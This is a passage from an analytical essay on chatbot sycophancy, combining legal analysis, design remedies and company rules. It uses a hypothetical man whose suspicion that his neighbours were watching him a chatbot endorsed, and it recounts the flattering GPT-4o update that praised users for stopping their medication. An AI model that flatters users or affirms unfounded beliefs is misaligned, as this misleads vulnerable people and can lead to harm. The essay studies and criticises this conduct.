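Courts have gone further with feeds than with chatbots, mainly because the feed cases started earlier. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it to punish the companies. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its apps. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, as Bernard and Hendrix note.

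Four school districts had less success suing Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok for negligence and nuisance. A California appeals court refused to revive their claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts hadn't used the apps themselves, so the companies' design affected them only through their pupils.

The young woman's victory doesn't settle what caused other teenagers' problems. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors in the next test cases should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A chatbot company could similarly ask what else was happening in the man's life when he became convinced that people were watching him.

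The addiction plaintiffs are suing over features such as endless scrolling rather than particular posts, which also avoids much of the problem that *Winter* creates. A family suing Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide, similarly objected to the algorithm that had allegedly targeted vulnerable children with it. The court rejected the claim because, as Tone quotes it, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

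Sycophancy falls somewhere between a design feature, like endless scrolling, and content, like a television series. The man's lawyer could call it a design feature because the chatbot was trained with a tendency to agree, whether the subject is neighbours, vaccines or a scientific discovery. The company's lawyer could answer that scrolling tires people out whatever is on the screen, whereas the chatbot's agreement affected the man only through the meaning of a sentence about his suspicion.

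## What each view asks of chatbot design

Developers can reduce sycophancy however a court classifies it. It is less obvious what the chatbot should have told the man instead of "Your suspicion makes sense", because the four positions disagree about what was wrong with that reply.

### Objecting and taking things back

If the company has a speaker's duties, the man should get what a good friend would give him, starting with an honest doubt:

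> "I don't think a moving curtain and a parked van show that your neighbours are watching you. You'd see both on most streets. Have you noticed anything else?"

This accepts what he saw and questions only his interpretation of it. It doesn't claim that nobody is watching him, which the model couldn't verify.

A friend would also take back an earlier mistake. Suppose the chatbot agreed with him at first, and he now asks how far the camera in the van can see. It should reply that it had no good reason to agree and doesn't know of any camera. This may be hard to train, because Mehta's team found that a chatbot's delusional messages make its later ones more likely to be delusional. Developers could start practice conversations with the model's mistake already in the text and reward replies that correct it.

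Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* sensibly recommends that an AI adviser disagree directly, give its reason without lecturing and move on, leaving the decision to the user. The adviser should disagree more readily when the stakes are high, so a chatbot should question the man before he confronts anyone.

A chatbot that questioned every suspicion would be as uninformative as one that endorsed them all. Developers could test for this with pairs of messages, one reporting only a van and the other also reporting a freshly drilled hole in the wall. If the chatbot expresses equal doubt about both, it is no better at weighing evidence than one that endorses both.

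### Making the reply read like an instrument's

If nobody speaks when a chatbot replies, the company shouldn't make it look as though somebody has. The reply would lose its "I" and its air of having considered the matter:

> "This text is automated. No person has assessed this situation, and the program cannot observe the street. The moving curtain and parked van described in the message are both common where there is no surveillance."

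Voinea and colleagues recommend several changes of this kind, although they start from a duty of care and regard chatbots as fictional characters. They would remove human-like traits such as first-person language, limit memory and personalisation, and remind users at important moments that nobody is there. Their example of such a reminder is Character.AI's notice that "everything Characters say is made up".

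That notice suits a companion chatbot better than a general one, whose users need to know which statements are true. It would also have told the man little, because he already knew he was using a program. A more useful notice could state how often the chatbot agrees with suspicions that turn out to be false, much as a thermometer's packaging may state that it is accurate to within half a degree. The man could then have worked out how weak the chatbot's agreement was as evidence. The company would first have to measure the rate separately for different kinds of question, since a model that rarely agrees with false suspicions about medicine may agree more often with false suspicions about neighbours.

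A drawback of impersonal wording is that some people want warmth. Someone who has just lost a parent may know that nobody is there and still prefer a kind sentence to a label. The argument for impersonal wording is strongest for replies that assess a claim and much weaker for replies that only offer comfort.

### Watching where a conversation goes

On the control view, a single reply matters less than the direction of the conversation. A prudent company might accept a mild answer to the man's first message but not to his fifth, sent at two in the morning, when he is asking how to disable the camera:

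> "You've described the same curtain and van all evening, so there's no more evidence now than when we started. Please don't touch their property. Could someone you trust come and look at the street with you tomorrow? If you feel in danger tonight, call the police."

To produce this at the right moment, a company has to test long conversations before release and detect risky ones afterwards. Voinea and colleagues propose deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, software that flags signs of distress, outside audits, and displays that show users how long and how often they chat. If grave harms keep occurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, they think the company may have to restrict the chatbot to controlled settings or withdraw it. They haven't tested whether these measures work.

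A Stanford team that studied transcripts from 19 users makes similar proposals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the team wants developers to measure how readily a model contributes to delusional spirals and perhaps to add filters that flag them. It also wants lawmakers to set standards for flagging sensitive conversations, require companies to disclose more about how they tune models for safety, and write clear rules for what happens when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence. The researchers acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle to the filters.

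That problem is serious. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 people in every million. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so only about 6 per cent of those flagged would have shown the signs.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a user is flagged. If the model only becomes slower to agree, the 10,000 lose very little. If an employee reads their messages, about 16 people lose their privacy for each one who might need help.

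### Handing over the controls

People who hold the user responsible want the chatbot to inform his choice and then leave it to him:

> "You've told me what makes you suspicious. I can give you the case that they're watching you, the case that they aren't, or both. I often agree with people too easily, so I suggest both."

They would also want a visible button for opposing evidence and settings for how bluntly the chatbot disagrees. OpenAI moved partly in this direction after it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, the company promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, arguing that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. By January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, users could choose a base style and adjust features such as warmth and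 emoji use.

The argument about 500 million people works well for tone but badly for accuracy. People can reasonably disagree about emojis, but a user's liking for encouragement doesn't make the van any more suspicious. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. Tone can adapt to the context without anyone asking, whereas truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that change only if someone explicitly tells the model to change them.

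That rule protects a user who asks for a one-sided case and remembers doing so. It protects the man less if he told the chatbot in March to take his side in everything and has forgotten by the time he asks about the van in June. The chatbot could mention the old instruction whenever it affects an answer. But he may never have opened the settings, so the default behavior matters more to him than the available options.

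### Where the demands conflict

To retract a statement, a chatbot seems to need to say "I" and remember what it told the man, but on the view that nobody is speaking, it should do less of each. The company could resolve this conflict by correcting the mistake in its own name. A notice in the chat could read, "Our system told you on Tuesday that your suspicion made sense. It had no basis for that, and we withdraw it." The man would then know that the company is responsible, and nobody would have pretended that the program was sorry.

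The conflict over memory is harder to settle. A company has to keep some record of the man's chats to notice that he has brought up the van every night for three weeks. If the chatbot uses that record in its replies, it can seem more like a friend and carry his suspicion into conversations about other things. The company could use the record only for safety checks, but a hidden file is worse for his privacy than a memory he can read and delete. Letting him see the file would help, though it might alarm a man who already thinks people are watching him.

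Monitoring can also conflict with the user's settings. If he has asked the chatbot to agree with him and the conversation turns towards breaking the neighbour's window, the control view requires the chatbot to stop agreeing. Defenders of the user view can accept this, because the neighbour never agreed to those settings. They have more reason to object if the company overrides the settings merely because he is about to waste a weekend on a silly theory, since competent adults are entitled to waste their own time.

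### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

The GPT-4o update flattered people about more than their ideas. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that Reddit users discussed its replies to people who had stopped taking their medication. One read, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey."

In its second account, OpenAI admitted that its pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so even if they had all worked as intended, they could have missed harm to users from the chatbot's agreement with them.

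OpenAI's withdrawal of the update shows how much control a company has over its chatbot. The update had reached all users by Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle changes. It hadn't announced this update because it expected few people to notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026.

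These promises fit the control view well, and the announcements also help users judge what they are reading. Under the speaker view, OpenAI should also have withdrawn the harmful replies its model had already given. Restoring the old version protected the next person who asked, but someone whom the model had congratulated on stopping their medication could go on relying on that reply. A message in the same chat would have been the obvious way to withdraw it, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting these users.

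OpenAI and its competitors also face an incentive problem. In the experiments by Cheng's team, people rated flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that chooses between versions by asking users which they prefer will tend to choose the more flattering one. OpenAI's first response was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this may not be enough, because a man who has become certain of his beliefs about his neighbours may be satisfied with his chatbot for years.

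OpenAI has since said that it aims to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A small change in March 2026 fits this aim: OpenAI reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in the replies of GPT-5.3 Instant. Outsiders can see whether such phrases disappear, but they can't easily see what a company rewards in training.

### What the companies' own rules require

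In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells models to acknowledge what a user feels without affirming or escalating an unfounded belief that might cause distress. The example is a user who thinks newscasters can read his thoughts. The unacceptable reply begins "That makes perfect sense", which is nearly what the man was told. The acceptable reply asks whether he has ever thought something that the newscasters didn't mention, so that he looks for evidence on both sides.

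If the same user adds that the newscasters are stressing him, that question is no longer enough. The model should decline to explain why they would single him out, mention that stress can cause such experiences, and suggest that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts.

The man's case is harder than either of these because neighbours do sometimes spy on people, while newscasters never read minds. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user reports that someone is hanging around outside late at night and won't leave. The approved reply immediately gives safety steps, starting with the emergency services, without questioning the story. That is right for an urgent report of something the user can see, but the man reported only a curtain and a van and inferred the rest. The latest revision, from August 2026, seems to fit his case better. OpenAI says it clarifies how models should handle false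 or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

The Model Spec also ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can switch off the rule against encouraging delusions, while a user can explicitly set aside the rules on objectivity and even on lying. In effect, OpenAI follows the control view where it sees a danger to someone and the user view elsewhere. This division is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the model recognising delusions. If the model wrongly treats the man's suspicion as an ordinary opinion, it will agree with him as he wishes.

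OpenAI also tells the model never to change the subject or end the chat in conversations about mental health, so it can slow a spiral only through what it writes. This avoids abandoning someone in distress, but may also prolong a spiral. When a user presses the model to take a side, it should remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's views. That reminder is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company makes each assertion by proxy, but OpenAI could still be answerable for its policy, since it wrote and published it.

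Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is closer to the speaker view. Anthropic applies its honesty standards to Claude's sincere assertions, but not to role play or persuasive essays that a user has asked for, so it treats Claude as though it can assert things. The standards require Claude to be truthful, to be no more confident than the evidence allows, and not to manipulate people. They also rule out "epistemic cowardice", Anthropic's term for giving vague answers to avoid saying something unwelcome. Telling a user "Your suspicion makes sense" fails the standard on confidence even if the neighbours turn out to be spies.

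The same document also warns that the risk of Claude being too cautious or unhelpful is just as real as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest. A chatbot that answered every worried question with a crisis number would also break Anthropic's rules.

### One company's doubts, multiplied

A company that trains its model to object to the man's reasoning influences everyone who asks a similar question, and in the same direction, whereas a friend who objects influences only him. Anthropic points out that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so their choices are closely correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. It therefore wants Claude to be wary of pushing its own views and to help people reason well by their own standards. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow users' instructions in most cases. It writes that if it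 trained them to obey only when they judged that obeying was good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

This worry is a strong reason for restraint about politics and religion, where a small push on millions of people could change a country. It is a weaker objection to asking the man what else he has noticed, because people with different evidence will give different answers. If the chatbot had told everyone that neighbours never spy, it would have pressed a false view on them.

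Leaving out the evidence isn't neutral either. A model that agrees with every user strengthens the views that millions of people already hold, even though it promotes no single view to all of them.

### How well the rules work so far

OpenAI has tested how closely its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document, and had another model grade each reply from 1 to 7. Only replies graded 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

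These scores cover the whole rulebook, including rules about formatting and confidential instructions, so they don't measure how often a model flatters people. They also leave out long conversations, where the spirals happen. If each reply independently had an 87 per cent chance of complying, all five replies to the man would comply only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Real replies aren't independent, since a model tends to continue as it began, so the risk could be lower than this calculation implies after a good start and higher after a bad one.

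*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 Anthropic study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is closer to the man's problem. It found sycophancy in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, well above the other subjects. A quarrel with the neighbours is at least close to the second group. In both areas the user usually gives the only account of what happened and the model cannot check it, so general rules about honesty may help least with these subjects.

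Researchers have tested few design remedies in experiments with real users. The best tested are two that Costello and Pelrine's team tried against conspiracy beliefs: instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information, and holding a second conversation to correct false claims. Simulations suggest that warnings and truthfulness reduce spirals but don't end them. Nobody seems to have tested the remedy most important to the speaker view, a chatbot that goes back to a user days later to retract something it said.

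### What the law already requires

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must also maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

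New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Its reminders that the user isn't talking to a human apply to adults as well as minors.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader disclosure rule. Article 50 requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 for this duty to begin. Article 50 doesn't require a crisis procedure.

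OpenAI's own rules for teenagers go further than disclosure. When a conversation becomes risky, OpenAI wants its models to offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek help offline from people they trust. If the danger is imminent, the models should urge them to contact emergency services. But OpenAI can change these rules whenever it likes, without the legislation needed to relax SB 243.

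These disclosure and crisis rules would have done almost nothing for the man, because he is an adult, knew he was using a chatbot, and wrote nothing about suicide. None of the rules requires a chatbot to question an unfounded belief. Legislators have good reason to hesitate over such a requirement, since officials would have to decide which beliefs were unfounded, and in the US it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. A narrower law could require companies to measure and publish how often their models agree with users who are wrong. Regulators could enforce it with invented test users, without reading anyone's chats or taking a position on the man's belief about the van.
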